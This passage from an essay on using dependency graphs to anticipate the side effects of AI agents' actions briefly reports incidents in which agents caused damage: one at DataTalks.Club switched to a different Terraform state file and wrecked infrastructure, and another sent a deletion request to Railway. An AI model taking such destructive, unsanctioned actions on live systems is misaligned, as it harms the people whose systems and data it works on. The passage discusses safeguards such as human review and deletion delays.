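A larger graph also has to match the live system. Terraform's state file already maps infrastructure, and at DataTalks.Club the agent caused the damage by switching to a different copy of it. Grigorev has since moved the file to shared online storage, and he now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

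For repeated requests, a graph can record which services accept idempotency keys, and a designer can then require the agent to use them. If a service doesn't accept them, the graph still can't show whether a particular request is in progress.

Unknown systems are harder to include. OpenAI had no dependency model of the Medicare server, and Services Australia's model would presumably have shown the website as its programmers intended it to work. A designer could assume that any outside system might contain a serious flaw, but a penalty for that risk would apply to every web page the agent visits. A list of permitted sites would avoid this problem, but it would also rule out much of the agent's open-ended research.

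People and other agents can appear in a graph, but somebody has to estimate how they will respond. Past behaviour may be enough to predict routine responses, such as how many customers complain about a double charge, but it predicts rare events poorly. People also change their systems after something goes wrong. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested by programs, so a graph that correctly described the request the agent sent in April would be wrong about the same request today.
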